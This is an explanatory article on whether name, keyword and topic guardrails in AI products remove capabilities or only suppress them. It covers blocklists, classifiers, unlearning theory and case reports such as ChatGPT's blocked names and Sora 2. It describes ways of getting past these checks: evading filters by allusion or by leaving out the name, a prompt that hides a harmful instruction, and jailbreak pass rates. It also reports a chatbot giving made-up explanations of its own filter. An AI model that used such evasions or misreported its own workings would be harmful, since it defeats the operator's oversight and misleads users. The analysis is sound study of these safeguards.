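# Name and keyword guardrails in AI systems, and whether the capability behind them remains

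## How name, keyword and topic guardrails work, and what they act on

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is any measure meant to stop a system from producing certain outputs. Developers train some guardrails into the model itself. Others are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Many guardrails react to surface features of the text rather than to its meaning or possible uses. A surface feature is something a program can take directly from the characters or from a label, such as a person's name, a listed word, a topic or an exact passage. Companies use such guardrails to keep chatbots and image generators from reproducing copyrighted work, revealing personal data, depicting real people or helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

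A guardrail of this sort can work as intended and still leave the model as capable as before. Capability here means what a model can produce under some realistic prompt, setting or further training, whether or not it normally does. Suppression makes knowledge or a skill less likely to appear in outputs but leaves it in the model, while removal changes the model so that nobody can recover it. A chat user may not be able to tell the two apart.

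The difference is in the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each part of a neural network influences the next. Given some text, a language model uses its weights to compute a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, which gives it the ability to continue almost any document. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights through further training on a smaller set of examples. An aligned (or instruction-tuned) model is a base model fine-tuned to answer questions and to decline some of them. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for lawyers, also distinguishes the model from the system a customer uses, which includes the interface and the filters as well as the model.

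### One request, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot company trained its model on web pages that included a novel by Ilse Varnholt, an invented author, along with some reviews and a few interviews. After a complaint, the company added her name to its blocklist, a fixed list of names, words or phrases that trigger a refusal, a rewrite or an error. A user now asks for the opening page of Ilse Varnholt's novel.

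The first kind of guardrail, the blocklist, only compares strings. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter in the guardrails sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Customers can list up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts and answers. Microsoft offers a similar list that also accepts patterns, each of which can cover several spellings. Exact matching can still allow some variation. The filter described in *Denied words*, a chatbot vendor's help page, ignores capitals and punctuation but skips partial matches, so an entry for "crypto" catches "CRYPTO" but not "cryptography".

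The filter matches Varnholt's name and stops the request. On Microsoft's service, the customer's software would receive an error. A new entry there can take about five minutes to take effect, and it changes little of the system because no retraining is involved. The entry for Varnholt also stops a question about a dentist named Ilse Varnholt. This is over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests because they share a word or topic with harmful ones. A question about the novel that leaves out its author's name gets through.

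Some systems rewrite a request instead of rejecting it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrites the user's text before that earlier image generator receives it, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a related rule that replaced the names of artists from the last hundred years with adjectives for their style. A rule like that would turn a request for a story in Varnholt's manner into a request for a terse, damp, northern story. This would remove her name from the prompt without changing the model's ability to write such a story.

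A topic classifier is a smaller model that labels a request or answer by subject and blocks or reroutes it. The operator describes a subject instead of listing words. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* defines a topic by a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and up to five optional sample phrases. The stock example is "investment advice". AWS advises against using topics to catch the name of a person or competitor, because the classifier labels a passage by its theme in context. So a company worried about Varnholt would need a word list for her name and a topic, perhaps "requests for the text of published novels", for other requests. The classifier can catch wordings that no list anticipates, but it makes different mistakes, because the same subject label can apply to requests from a worried saver and a fraudster.

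These checks run alongside the model. Microsoft passes both prompts and answers through a group of classifiers. AWS lets a customer attach the same guardrail to any text or image model (*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*), so the guardrail clearly does not alter the model itself.

Newer systems rely less on word lists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks requests against policy before they reach the image generator, and a second model that then reasons about the prompt's intent and examines both the inputs and the finished image. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added a card for version 2.6.) These checks can respond to meaning, which makes them much harder to compare with a blocklist. They still act on the image generator's inputs and outputs, and don't change its weights.

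If the request reaches the model, the model itself may decline it. Unlike the filters, trained refusal is in the model's weights, because developers fine-tuned the model on examples until it became likely to refuse certain requests. But that training targeted whether the model answers, and nothing about it would specifically make the model lose Varnholt's opening page. *Position* (2026), which argues against loose use of the term "machine unlearning", therefore counts refusal as enforced abstention, not deletion. Developers can also add a system prompt, hidden text that precedes every user's message and steers the model away from unwanted material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes such instructions as generally imprecise.

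The output filter comes last. It can run the word list again, label the answer by subject, mask personal details or, as Cooper and Grimmelmann mention, check the text against a database of copyrighted works. If Varnholt's novel is in the database, a long enough match blocks the answer even when her name appears nowhere in the conversation. By this point the model has already written the answer, so AWS charges the customer for the model's work when a guardrail blocks a response, but not when it blocks a prompt. If the customer keeps logs, the blocked text also appears there as plain text, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

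An output filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so its makers have probably trained it on pictures of him. As Bogen and colleagues point out, the system as a whole then contains information about Spider-Man even if the image model contains none.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sorts requests to a guarded system into four outcomes: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. Outsiders often cannot tell the first three apart. A missing answer is therefore poor evidence about the model, because in two of those cases the model did not refuse.

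### Measures that change the model

Two measures do aim at what the model holds. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. The developer picks a forget set, here Varnholt's novel, and a retain set of material that the procedure should leave intact, such as other novels and general prose. A common recipe, in the form that Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, give it, updates the weights $\theta$ like this:

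$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_r \nabla L_r(\theta) + \eta_f \nabla L_f(\theta)$$

$L_r$ and $L_f$ measure how badly the model predicts the retain set and the forget set. The symbol $\nabla$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and the two $\eta$ values set the size of each step. The minus sign moves the weights towards better predictions of the other novels, and the plus sign moves them towards worse predictions of Varnholt's. A forgetting step that is too large also damages the model's knowledge of similar material, while one that is too small fails to remove the novel.

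Shankar and colleagues point out that the procedure with the plus sign starts a new path from the finished weights rather than retracing the old one, so it isn't quite training in reverse. Calling a method "unlearning" therefore doesn't establish that it has removed anything. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods meant to remove from methods meant only to suppress. Suppression methods can act on the input, on the model's internal state partway through its computation, or on the final scores the software uses to pick the next word.

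The other measure is to leave the material out of the training data. In one respect this is easier than removing it from a trained model, because an engineer can find a file in a dataset and delete it before training begins, but can't look up a novel in a model's weights. OpenAI tried to filter the most explicit images out of the training data for DALL·E 3. If the model already exists, the developer has to discard it and train again from the start. A model trained in the same way but without the material to be removed (the "forget set") is called a reference model, and researchers use it to show how a model behaves when it has never been trained on that material.

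Even then, it is hard to decide which material to leave out. Dropping the file with Varnholt's novel leaves the reviews that quote it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man but keeps the snapshots of people in Halloween costumes. They add that a model may produce a particular phone number that was absent from its training data because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Leaving material out removes one source of an output, but the model may still produce something similar by generalizing from the rest.

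### Texts, facts and skills

In the Varnholt case, the company could be trying to keep users from getting her prose, the facts of her life or the ability to write as she does. A model stores these differently, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Reproducing Varnholt's prose depends on memorization, which means that a model's weights encode specific training data closely enough for someone to recover a near-exact copy. Memorization happens during training, before anyone uses the model. Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output memorized training data, while regurgitation covers any output of that data, whatever the user intended. For example, a user who asks for Varnholt's opening page and gets it has extracted it. If the user asks only for a gloomy first paragraph and gets hers, that is regurgitation but not extraction. Either can be checked by comparing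 the output with the original.

A company that wants to block a person's face has to deal with both memorized photographs and newly generated images, and a search for copied photographs finds only the memorized ones. Cooper and Grimmelmann give an example of each. One image is a slightly grainy version of a particular photograph from an image model's training data, which is evidence of memorization. The other shows a recognisable Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. No such photograph existed to be copied, so the model must have generalized.

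Extracting a novel's sentences with a prompt that contains only its title is evidence about the model, because the prompt contains none of those sentences. An old objection is that the prompt supplies the extracted text. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Cooper and Grimmelmann quote and disagree with, joked that with enough squinting and measuring one can read any newspaper article off a toothpick, but the rule for reading the toothpick would have to contain the article. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) similarly argues that the model under study generates the sequence itself during extraction, and that if only some prompts succeed, the information is unevenly accessible, which doesn't show that the prompt supplied it. This argument is weaker for longer prompts, since a user who pastes in half the page leaves the model less to contribute. It also settles only a technical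 question, and *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) warns against treating proof of memorization as proof of copying in the legal sense.

Facts are more diffuse than verbatim text, and a model may know how the novel ends even if it cannot recite a line of it. Varnholt's birthplace may appear in a dozen interviews in a dozen wordings, and the model does not store it separately. Shankar and colleagues explain that individual facts share weights with other knowledge, so deleting one can disturb related knowledge. Testers have no original text to compare the model's output against, so they have to ask it questions, preferably in many forms.

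A skill is even harder to trace to a particular document. A model doesn't learn to write terse northern prose or find flaws in software from a single page, so deleting one page will not remove the ability. Bogen and colleagues note that removal works on discrete pieces of data and cannot target general patterns such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule. Testers check for a skill by setting a task and grading the result, but a failure may only mean that they worded the request badly or gave the model too few attempts.

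Putting Varnholt's name on a blocklist stops many questions about her life, because people usually name the person they are asking about. It does much less to block her prose, which need not contain her name, and almost nothing to block imitations of her style.

### Who can reach what

How much these guardrails matter depends on what access a person has to the model. A chat user sees only outputs that have passed every stage. Shankar and colleagues call someone in this position a black-box adversary. Their gray-box adversary also knows something about the model's design, or knows that its developer applied an unlearning procedure. A white-box adversary has the weights and can watch the internal computation. Access can differ even among ordinary customers. OpenAI's outside testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, and the safeguards around the two sometimes differed.

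Companies also deliberately limit who can use some capabilities. Before releasing its model Astra in 2026, OpenAI described stronger training to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can halt unauthorized activity. It also planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first, which presupposes that the model can do that work.

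A fine-tuning customer sends examples to a company, which trains a version of its model on them. The customer never sees the weights but can change how the model behaves, including how readily it refuses. The company can keep its outer filters because requests still pass through its servers.

Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without a filter, fine-tune away its refusals, or try to restore what unlearning removed. Shankar and colleagues therefore match the safeguard to the threat. They say suppression can be enough against a chat user who wants copyrighted text word for word, but they call for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge, because the adversary may hold the weights. If Varnholt's chatbot company publishes its model, the blocklist will stay on the company's servers, while the published weights will contain whatever the model memorized of her novel.

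## What theory says about filters and about removal

A blocklist compares strings, but the company that writes it usually cares about meaning. Many strings can have the same meaning, since a translated sentence can keep its content without sharing a word with the original. The meaning of a string also depends on context. "Leave the mixture overnight" may be baking advice in one conversation and part of harmful instructions in another. A longer list helps only a little, because the text alone often doesn't determine what it means to the reader.

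Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a function that passes any string in a permitted set $P$ unchanged and replaces any other string with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The filter's rule is syntactic if membership of $P$ depends on a pattern in the text, and semantic if it depends on what the text means or does. A program can always check for a pattern, but their theorems are about semantic rules.

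### Limits on judging meaning

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, rules out a filter that can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would delete a user's files. The usual argument relies on the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. No procedure can do this. Given any program Q, we can seal it off so that it can't touch the files, then write a new program that runs Q and deletes the files afterward. The new program deletes the files exactly when Q stops, so a perfect filter would solve the halting problem. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real computers have limited memory and real prompts have limited length, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but they point to virus detection as a field where the problem is hard in practice anyway.

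Their second result does hold for strings of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible rewriting a user asks for, and that if a text is forbidden, so is every rewriting of it that the reader knows how to reverse. Under these assumptions, an output filter must permit everything or nothing.

In a toy case, a model can give four answers, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. If the model outputs A, a reader might apply a rule that swaps A and D, and so read it as D. The filter has no access to the reader's rule, so it has to forbid A, and by the same reasoning B and C. The general proof pairs equal-sized sets of permitted and forbidden strings in the same way.

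The proof assumes that every possible reader exists. A filter that took into account how likely such a reader was could let A through and would usually be right. Glukhov and colleagues also note that attackers typically don't know which answers the filter permits, and that the models of 2023 might not have been able to apply every rewriting. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they warn that the limitation on models weakens as models improve.

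*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that several permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, because facts build on one another and can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A filter that judges one answer at a time therefore can't guarantee anything about a collection of them. Restricting the chatbot to a short list of approved answers would provide a guarantee, but it would make the chatbot much less useful.

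### Limits from computing power

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a filter is usually smaller and faster than the model it guards. Its main theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that lead it to harmful outputs, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

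The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but slow to solve, however many computers work on them at once. The standard candidate is

$$f(n,r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Without the primes, the solver is thought to need $t$ squarings, one after another, so a $t$ of one billion means a billion steps. Whoever chose the primes can first shrink the exponent and finish in a few thousand.

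Software that generates text uses random numbers to choose among likely words. In the proof, a locked puzzle containing a harmful instruction replaces the random numbers used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell it from real randomness, so the prompt looks like any other. The model in the theorem recovers the puzzle, solves it and obeys the harmful instruction.

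That model exists only for the proof, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may look contrived. They reply that someone who filters a model without seeing inside it needs a filter that works for any model, so the theorem has to rule out only a universal filter. This seems right for a regulator dealing with an unknown model, but it is less persuasive for a company that trained the model itself and knows roughly how it behaves.

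A company could also avoid the theorem's limits by using a filter as powerful as the model. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that this would be slow and expensive. Their example of a smaller filter is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than leading chatbots have. The earlier version also argues that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need safeguards.

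A companion theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. It concerns harms that neither the model nor the filter can recognise, such as the distant consequences of a business plan. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A copy of Varnholt's opening page is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't rule out blocking it.

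Worst-case theorems also don't show how often a filter works. In the 2026 paper, Ball and colleagues tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around safeguards. Llama Guard 2 stopped about two thirds of them and ShieldGemma, a Google filter, stopped about a fifth. When Llama Guard also checked the answers, between 20% and 23% of the prompts got through both checks, depending on the model. Most people who ask for something forbidden don't use a known jailbreak, so a filter may well stop a larger share of their requests.

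### Removal as equivalence to retraining

The theorems about filters take it for granted that the model can produce the harmful output. Removal needs a definition of its own, and the usual one compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference model. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning requires

$$\Pr\big(U(A(D), D, D_f)\big) = \Pr\big(A(D \setminus D_f)\big)$$

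Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The equation therefore compares probabilities, and unlearning must produce each possible set of weights exactly as often as retraining would.

Approximate unlearning allows a gap. In the form used by Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, every set $S$ of possible models must satisfy

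$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no test result can be more than about 11% likelier for one model than for the other. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the permitted factor is 148, and at $\varepsilon = 50$ it has 22 digits, which is no guarantee at all. Developers turn to unlearning to avoid retraining, so they rarely have the retrained model to compare against. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls such definitions generally not auditable for this reason.

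A looser version compares only the two models' predictions. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that procedures using only the forget set can fail to meet even this version. The proof is for linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. One model learns dataset A and then B, another learns B and then A, and both undergo the same unlearning procedure. Each unlearning step multiplies part of the difference between their weights, so their predictions diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model.

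Yu and colleagues saw similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, where the damage that unlearning did to mathematics test scores varied by over 20% with the order of training. The proof assumes a single retrained target for both orders, and it doesn't cover procedures that also use a retain set, such as the recipe in the Varnholt example.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that a model's weights cannot show whether a training example was removed. Each training step averages over a small batch of examples, so a different batch without that example can produce almost the same step. A developer could therefore write a training log that leaves out the example and still leads to the existing weights. The researchers conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure used,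 and that an auditor has to inspect how the developer carried it out.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) disputes that data forging is a practical threat. It found that existing forgeries leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal variation between repeated runs of the same computation, so an inspector could detect them. But the source of a sentence can be unclear even without forgery. If two websites carried identical copies of Varnholt's novel and the company used both, no one could tell from the weights which copy the model learned a given sentence from.

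### Removal as absence of information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by the answer to a question instead of by a set of documents. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but one can imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the training data said so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. With $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

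$$I(U(\theta);Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta)) = 0$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the weights, and $H(Y \mid U(\theta))$ is what remains for someone who has the weights and unlimited skill at reading them. The difference, $I$, is the mutual information. If both years are equally likely, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the weights encode the year, no uncertainty remains, so they carry 1 bit of information about it.

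Suppose the developer trains the model to decline the question. The model gives the same refusal in both worlds, so a chat user who sees only that refusal gets 0 bits, although the weights can still contain the full bit. If the developer instead removes the fact, someone with the weights can do no better than guess at random, so their uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.

Partial removal falls in between. If someone can use the weights to pick the right year 90% of the time in both worlds, the remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.47 bits, so the weights carry at least 0.53 bits. This follows from Fano's inequality, which links the error rate of a guess to the information available. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) use the inequality in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* to interpret probes, which are small classifiers trained on a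 model's internal activity. The version they print is too loose for a yes-or-no label because its lower bound on the error never rises above zero, so the figures here come from the standard two-outcome version. Unlike the year example, their probes test whether a text belonged to the forget set, and a model can carry that information without being able to recite the text.

The mutual information cannot be measured directly, because nobody can rerun history with a different founding year for the WHO. Deeb and Roger therefore test many independent facts and use the share of right answers as a proxy. The facts must be practically impossible to guess, since general knowledge already rules out some answers, such as implausibly early founding years. The definition is hard to test on skills such as coding, where exercises overlap so much that practising some of them helps with the rest.

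The two definitions give different results when a fact has more than one source. In the table, the forget set is a single encyclopaedia article about the WHO.

| Model | Exactly equivalent to retraining without the article? | Information about the year in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse the question, with the year left intact | No | 1 bit |
| Retrained without the article, but with other pages that give the year | Yes | 1 bit |
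| Retrained without any text that reveals the year | No, it lacks more than the article | 0 bits |
| Every weight set to zero | No | 0 bits |

A developer who retrains without the article has deleted the item named in the request, but the model still contains the year. Setting every weight to zero removes the year and everything else, so the information condition is useful only together with a test of what the model should keep. Deeb and Roger also say that safety does not strictly require removal, because making information hard enough to reach could be enough. They prefer the stricter target because testers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach.

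### Deleting data and preventing outputs

The two definitions suit different requests. Bogen and colleagues trace much of the interest in unlearning to the European Union's data protection law, which lets people ask companies to erase their personal data. Such a request may not concern a model's outputs at all. With generative models, researchers also wanted to keep certain content out of the outputs, and they began to call both aims unlearning.

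A filter on outputs probably won't satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove a training example, and deleting data may not be enough to prevent an output. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that removes a person's records and retrains its model from scratch. The new model has still learned from data about similar people, so a user who supplies the person's address and demographic details might get a correct inference about the person's health. That inference combines general patterns with the details the user supplied, so there is no stored record to delete.

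A forget set that omits the Spider-Man costumes is too narrow, but a forget set can also be too broad. Bogen and colleagues suggest, half-seriously, removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model could no longer do most of what it was built for. They conclude that retraining from scratch, which researchers often call the gold standard, is itself hard to interpret because the result depends on a debatable choice of what to leave out.

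Shankar and colleagues sort unlearning by depth:

- Behavioural suppression means that the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompts.
- Representation-level attenuation means that the material has become weaker inside the model, and someone may still be able to recover part of it.
- True forgetting means that the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set, both in its outputs and internally.

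Attenuation makes recovery harder for the gray-box adversary described earlier but doesn't rule it out. None of the families of methods that Shankar and colleagues reviewed reached true forgetting, their top level. Because they define that level by retraining, a model could truly forget the encyclopaedia article and still give the year if other sources in its training data included it.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

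Whatever a tester does with the weights, the result can't contain more information about the answer than the weights did, unless the tester adds some:

$$I(\text{test result};Y) \le I(U(\theta);Y)$$

Recovering information from a model shows that at least that much remained in it. A failed attempt gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for every model, including one that retains everything.

A success must be unlikely to occur by chance. One right answer to a yes-or-no question about the WHO is weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time. Guessing would get ten such questions all right only once in 1,024 attempts, and would practically never produce a long passage of Varnholt's prose. The tester must also not have supplied the answer, for example in the prompt or in further training.

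Showing that a capability is absent would mean ruling out every possible method of recovering it. Deeb and Roger include this requirement in their formula for a good unlearning method, which minimises the accuracy of the most successful possible attack. In practice, a tester can try only some attacks. Deeb and Roger note that probes found little in models altered by a method called RMU, yet jailbreak prompts could still draw out the knowledge, so a tester who used only probes would have passed those models. They acknowledge that their own test has the same limit. It retrains a model on some of the unlearned facts and checks whether others return, so it might miss facts that a method had hidden in separate parts of the model.

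Goel and colleagues describe their measure of leftover information as a lower bound, so a high score means that a lot of information remains. Because the true amount may be much higher than the score, a score near zero can't certify unlearning, although they suggest it might.

A mathematical proof about the removal procedure can support a claim that something is gone, but only where the proof's assumptions hold. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that can expose false guarantees. They train a model with a random half of certain batches included, unlearn those batches, and try to guess from the result which ones they had used. Guesses that beat chance over many runs give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The proof for one unlearning method assumes a convex error surface, roughly a single valley with no separate dips. On an image classifier that breaks this assumption, the audit gave a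 lower bound of 142.5, so the proof's guarantee did not carry over to that model.

Low scores were much harder to interpret. Pushing a model away from its forget set, the step with the plus sign in the Varnholt recipe, scored 0.17 on a small model of Shakespeare's text and about 80 on the image classifier. Another method, whose proof did apply, scored about zero even when its designers' formula was set to permit an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000. A bound that loose guarantees nothing, so the low score could reflect either thorough unlearning or a weak audit.

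## Reports from deployed products: blocked names, characters and topics

Users of a commercial AI product can sometimes show, without access to the weights, that a guardrail has left a capability in place. They can do this when the company offers the same model elsewhere without the guardrail, or when a differently worded request succeeds. Journalists and customers have found examples of both over the past decade. In 2026 one developer removed most of the uncertainty by releasing a single model in two versions, one with topic guardrails and one without some of them.

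### The missing gorillas

In 2015 a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, promised a fix and stopped the app from applying that label to anything. Two former employees blamed the error on a shortage of photos of Black people in the training images, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), and removing the label does not correct that shortage.

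Eight years after the incident, reporters for the newspaper used the app to search a collection of 44 images. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included them all. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

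Google's software could probably recognise a gorilla all along. MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) reported that Cloud Vision, another Google image service, tagged gorillas correctly while Photos did not. In 2023 The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web with a photo. Lens did not name the animal but offered pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. Cloud Vision and Lens may use different models from Photos, so this evidence about Photos is indirect.

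But Alciné's complaint was about a different ability, reliably telling a Black person from an ape. With the label blocked, users can't see whether the app would still make the mistake. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google could now make the distinction but was unwilling to risk another error.

Google Photos apparently blocked some other words in the summer of 2026. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a Reddit user's complaint that searches for common cannabis terms returned nothing, while a related word brought up the expected pictures. Searches for beer worked normally. This is one user's account, and Google had not yet replied to the site when the article was published. If the account is right, the app could still find the pictures but blocked some of the words people would use to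 search for them.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, did the same. If a user typed one of these names anywhere in a prompt, ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response and closed the chat. Other users soon reported the same problem with the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

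The block on Hood's name was probably the first. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and that Ars Technica journalists ran into the name block a few months later. A reader of the blog Techdirt had noticed the block earlier, about a month after Hood's threat.

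Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objects to the "we know why" in Ars Technica's headline. The objection is partly justified, because OpenAI explained only the Mayer block, telling The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The reasons given for the other blocks are inferred from what each man had said or done.

| Name | On record | Suggested reason for the block |
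|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened a defamation suit, after which OpenAI agreed to filter the false statements | OpenAI blocked the whole name to keep that promise |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him; says he never sued and OpenAI never contacted him | His public complaint |
| Guido Scorza | An Italian data protection expert who posted about using European law to have his data deleted from ChatGPT | A deletion request |
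| Jonathan Zittrain | Writes about AI and the internet; had not threatened to sue or asked for a block | None that fits well |
| David Faber | Nothing relevant | Possibly a deletion request |
| David Mayer | OpenAI called the block a mistake and lifted it | Unknown, and it is unclear which David Mayer, if any, was the cause |

Some of the simpler theories about the blocks failed when reporters tested them. The New York Times cites work by both law professors in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there and got no errors. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and ChatGPT answered normally. OpenAI blocked Turley's name even though he had never sued the company.

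Ars Technica found that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's API or in its test site for developers. If those services used the same models as ChatGPT, the models could write the names, and the filter was part of the chat product. 404 Media reported that the error appeared even when a user wrote Mayer's name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. A filter that only looked for the name in the prompt would have missed this, so the model had probably worked out the name before a filter on its output stopped the answer.

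Hood, however, objected to a false story, not to the model's ability to write his name, and none of these reports tested whether the model would still produce that story through the API. Deleting training data might not have helped either. The Washington Post article that ChatGPT cited against Turley never existed, so OpenAI could not have removed it from the training data.

The filter also affected other people with the same names. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Anyone who can put a blocked name in front of the model can also trigger the filter deliberately. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing Mayer's name in barely legible type could halt another person's session, and that person might not know why. Ars Technica suggested that a website owner could use a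 blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

OpenAI lifted the Mayer block within days of the first reports. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found the other five names still blocked in early December 2024. A company can change such a list in minutes, so a test from 2024 is poor evidence about the list in late 2026. When The Independent asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write Mayer's name, ChatGPT suggested privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. The model generated that answer like any other text, and there is no reason to think it had any information about the filter.

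### Characters and faces

Picture and video generators are harder to guard with word lists because a user can describe a person or character without naming them. In January 2024, a sexual fake image of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on the social network X. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* traced the image to Designer, Microsoft's image generator, and reported that the users who made it had avoided her plain name and explicit terms. The model behind Designer could therefore produce her likeness and sexual imagery, even if its filters blocked obvious requests.

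When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. Users filled the app with videos such as Pikachu shoplifting, and OpenAI quickly changed the rule so that owners had to opt in first.

The new guardrails blocked too much, including characters in the public domain. About a week after launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that the app was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. A request for Dracula in Paris triggered a warning about similarity to third-party content, although Bram Stoker published the novel in 1897.

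The guardrails also let through content they were meant to stop. In a later test, 404 Media found that Sora 2 refused prompts that named the Nintendo game *Animal Crossing* or the cartoon *American Dad*, but produced both when a prompt only alluded to them. One clip accurately recreated a particular game in the *Animal Crossing* series. The other looked as though it came straight from *American Dad* and had the show's recognisable voices.

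These clips differ in how much they reveal about the model. The prompt for the cartoon described the characters and gave some dialogue, so the user supplied part of the resemblance, though not the voices. The prompt for the game identified it indirectly and described nothing on the screen, so practically the whole picture came from the model. A third clip, of the streamer Hasan Piker, is weaker evidence. The hair, glasses and voice were similar to his, but 404 Media concedes that the face was not exactly his.

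404 Media also argues that Sora 2 could make these clips only because OpenAI had trained it on the originals. It says a real fix would mean removing them and retraining, and that Sora could not work without such material. The first claim is plausible for the game, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a particular title screen by generalizing from others. A few successful prompts can't settle the last claim, because nobody had built a version of Sora 2 trained without copyrighted videos.

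It is also unclear what kind of guardrail failed. 404 Media said it did not know exactly how OpenAI was moderating Sora 2. A word list would explain why Dracula was refused and indirect descriptions worked, but so might a badly tuned classifier. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) described checks on prompts and on outputs, including several frames of each video and a transcript of its audio. It listed sexual material, terrorist propaganda and self-harm promotion as examples of what the checks were meant to block. It doesn't explain how OpenAI screened for cartoon characters the previous autumn. OpenAI has withdrawn Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so nobody can repeat the tests on it.

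### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

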